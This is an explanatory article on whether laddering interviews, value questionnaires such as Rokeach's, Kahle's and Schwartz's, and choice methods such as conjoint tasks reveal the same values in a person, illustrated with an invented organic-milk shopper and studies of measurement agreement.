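# Do laddering interviews, value surveys and choices reveal the same values?

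## Three ways of finding out what a person values

In psychology and consumer research, a person's values are the broad goals that matter to them across many situations, such as security, freedom or the welfare of other people. *Basic Human Values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, defines them as desirable goals that vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. An attitude, such as a liking for organic milk, is narrower than a value, such as a concern for nature that affects what someone eats, how they vote and where they go on holiday. Researchers can't observe values directly, so they infer them from one of three kinds of evidence: the reasons a person gives when an interviewer keeps asking why something matters, the person's answers to a questionnaire about values, or the person's choices. Whether all three reveal the same values in the same person matters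 to anyone who has to rely on one of them, such as a marketer planning an advertisement or an engineer whose AI system must estimate what people want.

The interview method, laddering, began in clinical psychology. *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory* (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006) traces it to Dennis Hinkle's 1965 doctoral dissertation at Ohio State University. Milton Rokeach published his theory of values and the accompanying survey in 1973. Jonathan Gutman combined the two in 1982, applying Hinkle's interview to consumer products and taking his account of values from Rokeach. Lynn Kahle published a shorter survey in 1983. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) set out the laddering procedure step by step, and Schwartz published his own theory and survey in 1992.

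An invented shopper makes the differences between the methods easier to see. Ruth has two small children and usually buys organic milk.

### The laddering interview

A laddering interview starts from a difference the respondent notices between products. The interviewer shows Ruth three milks, one organic, one conventional and one long-life, and asks for one way two of them are alike but differ from the third. Ruth answers that two come from ordinary farms and one is organic. The interviewer asks which she prefers. She says organic, and the ladder starts from that preference. Reynolds and Gutman also describe other openings, such as asking why a respondent prefers her favourite brand to her second choice. A respondent can typically name ten to twelve differences within a product category, so the interviewer pursues only some, choosing by judgement or by having the respondent rate their importance.

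The interviewer then asks the main question, "Why is that important to you?" Ruth says that organic milk has no pesticide residues. The interviewer asks why that is important, and she says that the children drink it every day and she wants them to stay healthy. When the interviewer asks why their health is important, she stalls and says that it just is. Reynolds and Gutman expect this, and one of their remedies is to ask what would happen if the thing were missing. So the interviewer asks how Ruth would feel if the shop had only ordinary milk. "As if I weren't looking after them properly," she says. "It's my job to see that they eat well." She has nothing to add, so the interviewer moves on to another difference.

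Her ladder now has these rungs, from the bottom up:

- Attributes (features of the product): organic, no pesticide residues
- Consequences (what the features do for her): the children stay healthy, she is looking after them properly
- Value: still to be decided

Gutman called such a sequence a means–end chain, because the product is the means and the value is the end. The top rung of Ruth's ladder is still undecided, because her last answer is a remark about children and a job, which a researcher has to turn into a value. The researcher sorts all the respondents' answers into attributes, consequences and values, then draws up a list of summary codes, each broad enough for several people to share. Reynolds and Gutman give an example about wine coolers, which are ready-mixed, lightly alcoholic drinks. Their list has seven attributes, twelve consequences and only four values: accomplishment,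 family, belonging and self-esteem. One respondent avoids large bottles because half the drink goes to waste, and ends by mentioning responsibility for the household budget. Reynolds and Gutman code this answer as responsibility to family.

By that precedent, Ruth's value is "family". But the first half of her answer is about how she would feel about herself, and "self-esteem" in the same list includes self-worth and feeling better about oneself, so a second coder could reasonably choose "self-esteem". Reynolds and Gutman recommend checking reliability across several coders, which would reveal this disagreement. If both coders had chosen "family", though, the check would not show whether Ruth would have chosen it herself.

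The raw data in laddering are therefore just a few words. To call the result Ruth's value, a researcher must assume that the code preserves what she meant and that the links in the chain existed in her mind before anyone asked about them. The second assumption is more doubtful. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues report a common criticism that repeated "why" questions can push people to artificial levels of abstraction as they search for arguments to justify what they do. The published wine-cooler transcripts provide some support for this criticism. More than one respondent remarks on never having thought about the matter before. In another interview, the respondent cannot say why wine coolers are good at parties, so the interviewer asks why the respondent's friends serve them. The respondent guesses that the friends want to impress people and that this has to do with their self-esteem. "Self-esteem"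 then goes at the top of the ladder, even though the respondent was guessing about other people's values.

Laddering is also slow, as an interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes. Reynolds and Gutman get two or three ladders from about three-quarters of respondents and no more than one from the rest. The number depends on how much the respondent cares about the product.

Published studies usually report a summary of many ladders. The researcher counts how often each element leads to each other element across all respondents, discards the links that only a few people made, and draws the rest as a tree called a hierarchical value map. With 50 to 60 respondents, the cut-off is usually between three and five mentions. If enough people link organic to health, and enough others link health to family, the map will show a path from organic to family even if no single person described the whole path.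 Because the map describes a group's ways of thinking about milk, comparing Ruth's laddered value with her survey answers requires her own ladder.

### Four value surveys

In a value survey, Ruth gives numerical answers about values the researcher has chosen, and no question mentions milk. Four questionnaires recur in the research: the Rokeach Value Survey (RVS), Kahle's List of Values (LOV), the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) and Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). The RVS and LOV formats below follow *Value-System Segmentation* (Kamakura and Novak, 1992), and the SVS and PVQ formats follow Schwartz. Ruth's answers are invented.

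| Survey | Contents | Task | One of Ruth's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVS | 18 terminal values (end states worth reaching) and 18 instrumental values (ways of behaving) | Rank each list by importance as guiding principles in life | Family security: 1st of 18 |
| LOV | 9 terminal values | Pick the top two, then rate all nine on a nine-point scale | Warm relationships with others: in the top two |
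| SVS | 56 or 57 items, each with a short explanation | Rate each as a guiding principle "in MY life", from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance) | Protecting the environment: 5 |
| PVQ | 40 short portraits of people of the respondent's sex | Say how like her each person is, in six steps from "very much like me" to "not like me at all" | A woman who believes people should care for nature: "like me" |

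Ranking the values in the RVS is hard. Its terminal values are a comfortable life, an exciting life, a sense of accomplishment, a world at peace, a world of beauty, equality, family security, freedom, happiness, inner harmony, mature love, national security, pleasure, salvation, self-respect, social recognition, true friendship and wisdom. Ruth puts family security first without much thought, but she also has to decide whether inner harmony belongs above or below true friendship. Hollen, in *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, a 1967 master's thesis written under Rokeach, defends ranking because people face the same problem in life, where they often reach one goal only by giving up another. But a rank doesn't show how much someone cares about a value, so two people who both put freedom third may care about it to very different degrees.

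Kahle's shorter list keeps the terminal values that bear most directly on a person's own life. Its nine items are self-respect, self-fulfilment, a sense of accomplishment, being well respected, fun and enjoyment, excitement, warm relationships with others, a sense of belonging, and security. A shopper who buys organic milk for the sake of the countryside has no obvious way to register that on the LOV, and the nearest item on the RVS is a world of beauty. The SVS has items for protecting the environment and for unity with nature. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written while researchers were planning the European Social Survey, faults Rokeach's list for leaving out tradition and power and for having no theory behind its choice of items.

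Schwartz's own surveys rest on a theory of ten values, which he derives from individuals' biological needs, the requirements of coordinated social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. Self-direction is independent thought and action, stimulation is novelty and challenge, and hedonism is pleasure for oneself. Achievement is success through competence that others recognise, and power is status and control over people and resources. Security is the safety and stability of oneself, one's relationships and society. Conformity is restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules, and tradition is respect for the customs of one's culture or religion. Benevolence is concern for the welfare of the people one sees often, and universalism extends that concern to everyone and to nature. Schwartz arranges the values in this order around a circle, with universalism next to self-direction,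 and conformity and tradition sharing a single slice. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, striving for personal success (achievement) often gets in the way of helping others (benevolence). The circle has two axes, one running from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism shares something with both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations, and Schwartz (2022) says that people everywhere experience the conflicts along both axes.

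The "family" at the top of Ruth's ladder is not one of the ten values in the SVS. The SVS counts family security as a marker of security, and being helpful and being responsible as markers of benevolence. Ruth's answer matches security if she meant keeping the children safe and benevolence if she meant doing right by them, but coding it as "family" loses that distinction.

On the SVS, Ruth's score for each value is the average of her ratings for the items that measure it, from three items for hedonism to eight for universalism. Some people rate almost everything as very important, so Schwartz recommends correcting for each person's overall average, either statistically or by subtracting it. Suppose Ruth averages 5.8 on the benevolence items and 4.9 across the whole survey. Subtracting gives her a corrected score of 0.9. A neighbour who averages 5.0 on benevolence and 3.6 overall gets 1.4,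 and so counts as giving benevolence a higher priority than Ruth does, despite rating it lower. Schwartz's reason for the correction is that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so the survey should measure their relative importance.

Portraits make the task more concrete. Schwartz designed the PVQ for children from age 11, older people and those without much abstract schooling, and the European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits. Instead of rating abstract words, respondents compare themselves with a person who has certain goals, and the researcher infers their values from the likeness. This inference requires that Ruth compare only goals. Schwartz points out that someone can value creativity without being creative. If Ruth reads about the woman who believes in caring for nature and answers "a little like me" because she remembers how often she drives to the supermarket,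 she has reported her habits rather than her values.

Every survey records a rank, a number or a ticked box. Treating that answer as a value means assuming that Ruth understands the item as the researcher does and reports her priorities candidly. Schwartz concedes in his proposal that self-reports might be lip service, but cites studies in Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to present themselves favourably was unrelated to the importance they gave to values. The assumption of shared understanding is less secure, especially on the LOV, whose items come without explanations. Kamakura and Novak used a statistical model to sort 1,331 people in a national survey into four groups by their whole ordering of the nine values. Of the 218 people who put warm relationships first, 52% fell into a group that also prized belonging and cared little for excitement, and 38% into a group devoted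 to fun and excitement. Kamakura and Novak conclude that the first group meant deep, lasting attachments, and that the second probably meant friends to have a good time with, or sexual relationships. They could only infer these meanings from the rest of each person's answers, but the split is large enough to make a single top-ranked word poor evidence of what a person cares about.

Surveys also show Ruth every value, whereas in the interview she had to think of values unaided. The two methods therefore differ in how much their results depend on salience (how readily a value comes to mind) and importance (how much weight she gives it).

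### A conjoint task and a shopping trip

In a conjoint experiment Ruth judges products whose features the researcher has varied systematically. Suppose there are eight milks, covering every combination of organic or conventional, €1.20 or €1.80 a litre, and glass bottle or carton. Ruth rates how much she would like to buy each one, from 0 to 10:

| | €1.20, glass | €1.20, carton | €1.80, glass | €1.80, carton |
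|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 9 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Conventional | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Each feature appears equally often with each of the others, so simple averages separate their effects. The organic milks average 7 and the conventional ones 4, with an overall mean of 5.5. The part-worth of organic, its estimated contribution to her liking, is therefore +1.5, and that of conventional is −1.5. The cheap milks average 6.5 and the expensive ones 4.5, so an extra 60 cents lowers the average rating by two points, while being organic raises it by three. On these figures, Ruth should be willing to pay about 90 cents more for a litre of organic milk, provided that the features' effects add up and each extra cent lowers her rating by the same amount. In many conjoint studies, people pick one option from a set instead of rating each, and the researcher estimates the part-worths that make the observed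 picks most likely.

Ruth never has to say what she cares about or why. She rates or picks options, and researchers estimate the part-worths from the pattern of her judgements. They also assume that she would behave the same way with her own money.

In the shop, Ruth spends her own money. Conventional milk costs €1.15 and organic €1.75, and she buys organic. Economists call this revealed preference, because the purchase suggests that organic was worth at least 60 cents more to her. Some weeks later organic costs €2.40, conventional still costs €1.15, and she switches to conventional. If her tastes have stayed the same, her premium for organic lies between 60 cents and €1.25, a range that includes the 90 cents from the conjoint task. Shop prices are not set to help researchers narrow this range, so it may stay wide for a long time. The inference also assumes that Ruth noticed both milks and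 both prices, and that she was choosing rather than repeating last week's shopping. Receipts alone cannot show whether someone buys from habit or thrift. The wine-cooler respondent who avoided large bottles first explained the purchase as habit, and mentioned waste and the family budget only when questioned further.

Even a perfect estimate of the premium wouldn't show why Ruth pays it. She might do so for her children's health, for the cows, for the soil or because her friends buy organic. Hollen cites a similar objection from a colleague named Beech, that two people can share an interest in civil rights but see it as serving entirely different values. Schwartz makes a similar point about behaviour: going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence all at once, at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The premium is enough for forecasting milk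 sales, but a researcher who wants to know Ruth's values also needs a theory of what organic milk is for, or has to ask her. Researchers can also write values into the task itself. Kamakura and Novak mention a study by Kennedy, Best and Kahle in which the options varied in the intensity of three LOV values, so the part-worths applied directly to the values. However, its respondents were then judging descriptions of values, much as they would on a survey.

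### One product or a whole life

Ruth's ladder, her conjoint ratings and her receipts all concern milk, while her survey answers concern her life in general. Reynolds (1985), in *Implications for value research*, drew a similar contrast between "micro" and "macro" approaches to consumer values. His example of a macro approach was VALS, a Stanford Research Institute scheme that sorts consumers into types by their survey answers, and his micro approach was the means–end chain. Reynolds and Gutman add that macro research describes the overall values of a group of buyers but leaves out the links between a product's features and the part it plays in their lives. Laddering interviews are used to find those links.

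Ruth's ladder and her surveys could therefore differ without contradicting each other. She might rank freedom second on the RVS and never mention it when she talks about milk, because milk doesn't affect her freedom. Inferring that family is a guiding principle of her life because "family" is at the top of one ladder takes an extra assumption. Gutman's theory provides one, that personal values play a dominant role in directing choices. A researcher could also test the assumption by laddering Ruth on cars, holidays and jobs to see whether family keeps coming up.

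Schwartz distrusts inferences from the specific to the general. His example is Ronald Inglehart's political surveys, which classified people as materialists or postmaterialists by the goals they chose for their country. One of these goals was "fighting rising prices". Schwartz describes an experiment in which Clarke and colleagues replaced it with "creating more jobs", and the number of materialists changed substantially. More people counted as materialists with the jobs item when unemployment was high, and with the prices item when inflation was high. A news story about contaminated milk in the week of Ruth's interview could distort her ladder in the same way.

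Laddering researchers accept this dependence on circumstances and even make deliberate use of it. In a study of fast-food restaurants, interviewers who only asked people to compare the restaurants heard about hamburgers and chicken, and the ladders went no higher. The interviews improved once each comparison was set in a situation, such as a mother out shopping with her children who wants to stop for lunch on the way home. Reynolds and Gutman argue that questions should specify a context because people consume products in particular contexts. If the interviewer had asked Ruth about the milk she buys for the office kitchen, she might not have mentioned the children.

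## What agreement between value measures means, and how far surveys agree with each other

To judge whether Ruth's ladder agrees with her survey answers, researchers need to define agreement and know how much they can reasonably expect. If two questionnaires about values agree only loosely with each other, a conversation about milk shouldn't be expected to match either of them closely. Studies that compare questionnaires provide this benchmark, though they are only indirect evidence about laddering.

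### Four kinds of agreement

The most basic kind of agreement is coverage, meaning that the same values appear on both measures. The LOV has no item for family, so a researcher who codes the top of Ruth's ladder as "family" has nothing on the LOV to compare it with, unless "warm relationships" or "belonging" is close enough. Two measures agree on group order if the values' averages across the whole sample fall in the same order on both, such as security above freedom and freedom above excitement. They agree on individual order if each person's values fall in the same order on both, so that if Ruth puts security above freedom on one, she does so on the other. They agree in prediction if both relate in the same way to a third variable, such as age, education or buying organic milk.

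A pair of measures can pass on one of these and fail on another. Imagine that 100 shoppers take two surveys, and that on each survey half of them put security first and half put freedom first:

| | Security first on survey B | Freedom first on survey B |
|---|---|---|
| Security first on survey A | 0 | 50 |
| Freedom first on survey A | 50 | 0 |

The totals match perfectly, 50 and 50 on both surveys, even though every shopper switched. If answers to survey B were unrelated to answers to survey A, each cell would hold about 25 people, and about half the sample would match by chance.

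A researcher can check individual order in two ways. One is to compare values within a single person's list, to see whether Ruth places security above freedom both times. The other is to compare people on a single value, to see whether the shoppers who score high on security in survey A also score high on it in survey B. Researchers usually summarize this second check with a correlation, which runs from −1 (high scores on one survey go with low scores on the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect positive relation). The two checks can disagree. If the wording of survey B adds two points to everybody's security score, the correlation for security stays perfect, but security may now rank above freedom on many lists where it ranked below it in survey A.

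If two surveys predict the same choice, that is only limited evidence that they measure the same value. If scores on two surveys each correlate at 0.5 with buying organic milk, the correlation between the surveys could be anything from −0.5 to 1. One survey might measure concern for health and the other concern for animals, both of which lead people to buy organic milk.

### Campbell and Fiske's test

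If security scores on two measures correlate at 0.4, both may reflect how much people care about security, or some people may tick high numbers whatever the question. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes a way to tell these explanations apart. It treats every test score as a mix of the trait being measured and the effects of the method. To separate the two, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and puts the correlations between all the combinations in a grid.

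Campbell and Fiske explain the grid with invented figures for unnamed traits and methods. If the traits are security and freedom, and the methods are an interview and a survey, part of their example looks like this:

| | Security, interview | Freedom, interview | Security, survey | Freedom, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, interview | (0.89) | | | |
| Freedom, interview | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
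| Security, survey | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Freedom, survey | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself. The figure of most interest is the 0.57 between the interview and survey scores for the same value, and Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for it:

- It should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
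- It should be higher than the correlation between different values measured by different methods, which is 0.22 here.
- It should be higher than the correlation between different values measured by the same method. The interview scores just pass, at 0.57 against 0.51. The survey scores fail, because security and freedom correlate at 0.68 on the survey.
- The values should show the same pattern of relations to each other under every method.

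Meeting the first requirement is evidence of convergent validity, meaning that different methods give matching results for the same value. The other three requirements concern discriminant validity, which is a measure's ability to tell one value from another. Campbell and Fiske think failing the third requirement is probably typical of research on individual differences.

Published data supported their pessimism. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with the test's courtesy scores. The ratings mostly reflected how well classmates thought of each child in general, which a researcher could not have detected from the ratings alone.

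Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as regions of one scale. Reliability is agreement between measures of the same thing that use methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between measures that use methods as different as possible. Agreement between two value surveys is closer to the reliability end. In both, respondents describe themselves privately using a fixed list, so a habit such as rating everything highly can affect the results of each. A laddering interview differs more from a survey, so comparing the two is a harder test, and we should expect lower correlations.

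### The limit that unreliable measures set

Unreliability also holds correlations down. If Ruth would answer a survey differently next week, her answers this week can't match another measure perfectly, however well both measures capture the same value. The standard formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Here r is a correlation, and "true r" is the correlation that two measures would show if neither contained any random error. If one measure has a reliability of 0.7 and the other 0.5, their product is 0.35, and its square root is about 0.59. A researcher should therefore expect to observe a correlation of no more than about 0.59, even if both measures capture exactly the same value. An observed correlation of 0.4 would then considerably understate the agreement, because it implies a true correlation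 of 0.4 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.68.

Some correlations stay low after this correction. In Kelley and Krey's data, the children's ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82 and the word-association scores only 0.28, which puts the ceiling on the correlation between them at 0.48. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.13 by 0.48 gives 0.27, so the two methods largely disagreed about which children were courteous, even allowing for the unreliable word-association test. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same people exaggerate on both, the observed correlation is already too high, and the correction inflates it further.

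### Salience and importance

Two measures can also disagree because one depends more on which values come to mind (salience) and the other on how much they matter (importance). Someone who has always lived in a peaceful country might rank "a world at peace" near the top of the RVS but never mention peace unprompted. Someone whose neighbor was burgled might talk about security all week, even though it is no more important to them than before.

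Researchers have studied what parents value in children using both open questions and standard lists. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a study of the qualities that Americans want in their children, describes how Duvall asked mothers in the 1940s to name five things that a good child does. Their answers varied widely, but the most common were obeying and respecting parents and pleasing adults. About 35 years later, Schuman and Presser asked parents a different open question and got very similar kinds of answers. Answers to open questions are hard to analyse, so most researchers now show people a standard list, which may suggest qualities they would not otherwise have considered.

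When a person leaves a value out of an unprompted answer, it may be unimportant to them or may not have occurred to them. The only way to find out which is to name the value and ask how much it matters. This problem affects coverage most. A survey and an interview can appear to give different lists of a person's values, even though the person would give the missing value the same weight in both if the interviewer mentioned it. Comparing surveys with each other cannot show how large this effect is, because every survey shows people the values.

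### Ratings against rankings

The simplest way to compare surveys is to use the same list of values and change only the task. *The measurement of values* (Feather, 1973) compared Rokeach's ranking procedure with rating the same values and with choosing between them in pairs, in a study of 382 psychology students. The average order of the values differed little between the three tasks.

A larger experiment was part of the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985), used this survey to compare ratings with rankings, and *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports results for 973 parents who took part. The researchers randomly assigned the parents to rank or rate 13 qualities in a child, including honesty, good manners, obedience, responsibility and an interest in how and why things happen. Those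 who ranked chose the three most desirable qualities and the best of the three, then the three least important and the least important of all. Those who rated scored each quality separately, from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

On average, the two groups of parents put the values in almost the same order. Honesty came first and "acting as a child should" came last under both tasks, and the rank correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.966. But each parent did only one of the tasks, so the correlation does not measure whether an individual parent would order the values the same way under both.

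The correlations between qualities were very different in the rankings and the ratings. In the rankings, self-direction (good sense, responsibility, curiosity) and conformity (obedience, manners, cleanliness) lay at opposite ends of a single scale, so parents who favoured one ranked the other low. In the ratings, they formed two separate clusters with a correlation of 0.678, so parents who rated self-direction highly tended to rate conformity highly too. A researcher would conclude from the rankings that parents choose between independence and obedience, but from the ratings that some parents care more than others about both.

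Ranking and rating each affect the correlations between qualities. The scores in a ranking always add up to the same total, so moving one quality up moves others down. If all 13 qualities vary equally from parent to parent, the average correlation between pairs is −1/12, or about −0.08, whatever the parents think. That is too small to produce two strongly opposed groups of qualities by itself, but it means the qualities can't all correlate positively the way they did in the ratings. In ratings, some people use the top of the scale for everything and others don't, which pushes every correlation up.

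To see which task gave the more useful scores, the researchers tried to predict parents' preference for self-direction over conformity from their occupation, education, income, race and religion. They first had to construct this preference from the ratings by taking a weighted difference between the two clusters. The background characteristics accounted for 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings. Protestants and Catholics appeared to value self-direction less than other people in the rankings and more in the ratings, although only the Protestants' lower score in the rankings was statistically significant. These results favour rankings, but earlier work on Rokeach's values was less clear. Rankin and Grube found in 1980 that ratings predicted other things slightly better than rankings did. In several studies, including Reynolds and Jolly's from the same year, repeated rankings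 matched each other a little more closely than repeated ratings.

If people who rate everything highly cause the difference, removing them should make it disappear. Krosnick and Alwin (1988) tested this in *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, using 466 adults from the 1980 survey. When they left out the people who gave nearly all the qualities the same high rating, the results from the ratings came to resemble those that rankings usually give. They argue that the people they removed had avoided hard choices, so rankings may be the better method. This is plausible but not certain, because a parent may sincerely consider honesty, manners and responsibility equally important, and ranking would force her to report an order that she doesn't have.

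None of this shows how well one person's ranking and ratings match. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites two earlier studies of Rokeach's values, by Moore and by Rankin and Grube, in which each person's two orders matched much less closely than the group averages did, mainly because ratings allow ties. But people in such studies often do one task right after the other, and the first can affect the second. Moore found that people gave lower ratings if they had already ranked the values.

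*Two of a kind* (Moors, Vriens and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by asking people about the same work values twice, two months apart. Some people ranked the values both times, some rated them both times, and the rest did one task and then the other. The groups who repeated a task provide a baseline for comparing the two tasks, because they show how much answers change even when the question stays the same. Moors and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar preferences, based on how high each rating was relative to the person's other ratings. A large share of people showed the same broad preferences in both tasks, such as caring more about interesting work than about pay. Individual agreement is therefore better than the raw scores suggest, at least for broad preferences.

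In two other studies that Moors and colleagues review, ratings and rankings agreed about the values at the top and bottom of people's lists but not about those in the middle. If the same holds for Ruth, the researcher can be fairly confident that family security comes first for her, but not that inner harmony ranks above true friendship.

### Best and worst choices against ratings

Best–worst scaling is a compromise between rating and ranking. People see a short set of options, pick the most and least important, then repeat this with other sets. Lee, Soutar and Louviere applied it to Schwartz's ten values in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*. Respondents worked through 11 sets, in which each value appeared as a line of three SVS items, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving". A person's score for a value is the number of times they chose it as most important minus the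 number of times they chose it as least important, all divided by the number of times it appeared. If benevolence appeared six times, and Ruth chose it as most important four times and as least important once, her score would be (4 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.5.

Lee and colleagues drew their respondents from an online panel in Western Australia and assigned them at random, so that 404 people did the best–worst task and 202 filled in the SVS. The averages were:

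| Value | SVS rating (−1 to 7) | Best–worst score (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.51 | 0.40 |
| Universalism | 4.36 | 0.13 |
| Security | 4.36 | 0.06 |
| Self-direction | 4.36 | 0.18 |
| Conformity | 4.36 | 0.13 |
| Achievement | 4.14 | −0.03 |
| Hedonism | 3.58 | −0.02 |
| Stimulation | 3.29 | −0.09 |
| Tradition | 2.97 | −0.22 |
| Power | 1.89 | −0.55 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.96, almost the same as for the parents in 1980. Benevolence comes first on both measures, and stimulation, tradition and power come last in the same order. But the ratings hardly separate the values in the upper half of the table. Self-direction, universalism, conformity and security have exactly the same average rating, while the best–worst scores put self-direction first among the four and security last.

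The best–worst scores also reproduced Schwartz's circle better than the ratings did. Lee and colleagues mapped the ten values from each set of scores, placing values closer together the more strongly they correlated, and compared the order around each map with the order Schwartz predicts. The correlation was 0.99 for the best–worst scores and 0.73 for the ratings. In the map from the ratings, achievement and security lay near benevolence instead of on either side of power. The uncorrected ratings also predicted behaviour badly, because people who rated one value highly rated most of the others highly too, so most values appeared to be linked to the same behaviour. When Lee and colleagues corrected for each person's average, as Schwartz recommends, the ratings predicted behaviour about as well as the best–worst scores.

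Some of these differences may come from the best–worst task's better items, not just from the change from ratings to choices. The task used three items for every value, chosen because they had performed most consistently in earlier studies, whereas the full SVS has more items for most values, including some weaker ones. And because nobody did both tasks, the 0.96 is another figure for group order and doesn't show whether Ruth's best–worst scores would match her ratings.

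### Questionnaires with different contents

The RVS and the LOV differ in their lists of values as well as in the task. Beatty, Kahle and colleagues (1985), in *Alternative measurement approaches to consumer values*, conclude that both surveys have convergent and discriminant validity for consumer research, and that people give some answers on both to make a good impression. They suggest that the LOV may suit some studies better because it is simpler and captures more of how values influence daily life. Their verdict deserves some caution because Kahle had devised the LOV.

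The two surveys differ most in coverage. Kamakura and Novak matched the LOV's items to seven groups of values that Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky had proposed before Schwartz settled on ten. The RVS has items in all seven groups, but the LOV covers only five. It has no items for concern about other people's welfare (such as equality and being helpful on the RVS) or for obeying social norms (being obedient and polite on the RVS). Only two LOV items, self-respect and a sense of accomplishment, are identical to items on the RVS. The others merge several of Rokeach's items or make one of them more general. "Security" on the LOV, for example, includes both family security and national security, which are separate items on the RVS. Ruth would probably rank these two far apart, so her single LOV score could match either or neither.

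The SVS and PVQ are easier to compare, because Schwartz designed them to measure the same ten values. In *Measuring Values in Environmental Research*, Bouman, Steg and Kiers (2018) ran two studies comparing shorter versions, which covered four kinds of value that influence environmental behaviour: concern for nature, for other people, for one's own resources and for pleasure. In the SVS version, people rate "preventing pollution" as a guiding principle, while the PVQ version describes someone who thinks it is important to prevent environmental pollution. Both versions were reliable and gave very similar results. They also had similar correlations with people's beliefs about climate change, support for environmental policies and energy use. Respondents slightly preferred the PVQ version.

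Here two surveys agree in both content and prediction, though Bouman and colleagues made this easy by wording each portrait almost the same as the SVS item it replaced. Their studies show that describing a person instead of naming a principle makes little difference when the idea stays the same. For two independently written surveys to agree, they would also have to choose the same ideas.

Agreement between the SVS and PVQ is also weak evidence about whether either measure can distinguish neighbouring values, which is the discriminant half of Campbell and Fiske's test. Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz’ Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, examined this in a representative sample of 1,966 Germans who answered the 40-item PVQ. Earlier analyses of the shorter version in the European Social Survey had found three pairs of values too closely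 related to separate: universalism and benevolence, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement.

The German data showed similar problems. Tradition and conformity correlated at 0.76, even after Beierlein and colleagues dropped two of the four tradition items to improve the fit. Universalism split into concern for society and protection of the environment, which correlated at 0.70, but concern for society correlated almost as strongly with benevolence, at 0.69. An item about being rich, which Schwartz meant to measure power, also reflected the part of achievement that concerns showing off one's success. Neighbouring values on the circle should correlate, but these correlations are high enough to make the boundaries between the values doubtful.

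Better items can help separate similar values. In a second study, Beierlein and colleagues chose 33 items from an experimental version of the PVQ and measured 11 values separately, including the environment as its own value. With the standard surveys, though, a small mismatch is weak evidence of disagreement. If Ruth's ladder led to benevolence and her highest PVQ score was for universalism, the survey might have failed to separate the two. If her highest score was for power instead, that would be a real disagreement, because benevolence and power lie on opposite sides of the circle.

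### Whether respondents read the items as intended

Two surveys can give matching scores even when people have understood the words differently. In *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations*, Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil about the meaning of values, not their importance. In the first of seven studies, 109 psychology students rated all 120 pairs of 16 Schwartz items on a scale from completely different to extremely similar. Participants in later studies sorted values into piles or arranged them in space. The resulting maps broadly matched Schwartz's circle, so people seem to see roughly the relations between values that his theory describes.

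Similarity in meaning only weakly predicts similarity in importance, though. Coelho and colleagues cite a study by Pakizeh and others in which the judged similarity of two values correlated at only −0.26 with the gap between their importance ratings. The correlation is negative because people tended to give closer ratings to values they saw as more similar. A researcher therefore cannot treat two similar words as interchangeable when comparing surveys. Ruth might see "helpful" and "forgiving" as similar and still care much more about one of them.

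The LOV doesn't explain its items, so they are easier to misunderstand. Thompson (2009), in *Interpreting Kahle's List of Values*, asked 14 American undergraduates to write a paragraph defining each value. Some took security to mean protection from physical harm, some savings and a steady income, and others having people they could rely on. Three of the women described being respected as something everyone deserves, while most of the students thought a person has to earn it. This is a very small sample, and some students wrote only a word or two. Asking for a definition may also have led them to stress one example of an idea they all shared. But the split resembles the one Kamakura and Novak inferred for warm relationships. In both cases, two people could give the same answer on the LOV while valuing different things.

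Surveys that agree with each other may still share the same error. Peng, Nisbett and Wong (1997) checked value surveys against an outside criterion, the judgements of experts on Chinese and American culture. The differences the surveys found between Chinese and American respondents did not match the experts' predictions. Experts can be wrong about a culture, so the mismatch alone does not prove that the surveys were at fault.

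Later experiments strengthened the case against the surveys by testing a possible cause. *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* starts from the idea that people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. Someone who is very loyal to her group by American standards may rate herself as ordinary if the people around her are equally loyal. Experts agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, meaning that they give more weight to the group, but ratings of traits and attitudes did not show this difference. When the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with, the expected differences grew. People from different cultural backgrounds also differed more when they lived in the same country than when they lived in different countries, as expected if people in the same country share a standard of comparison.

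These experiments used measures of traits and attitudes, but the PVQ also has people describe themselves on a scale. The same thing could happen within a single town. If all of Ruth's friends buy organic food and campaign for cleaner rivers, her own concern for nature may seem modest to her, and her PVQ score will be modest too. Any other survey that prompted the same comparison would probably agree with the PVQ.

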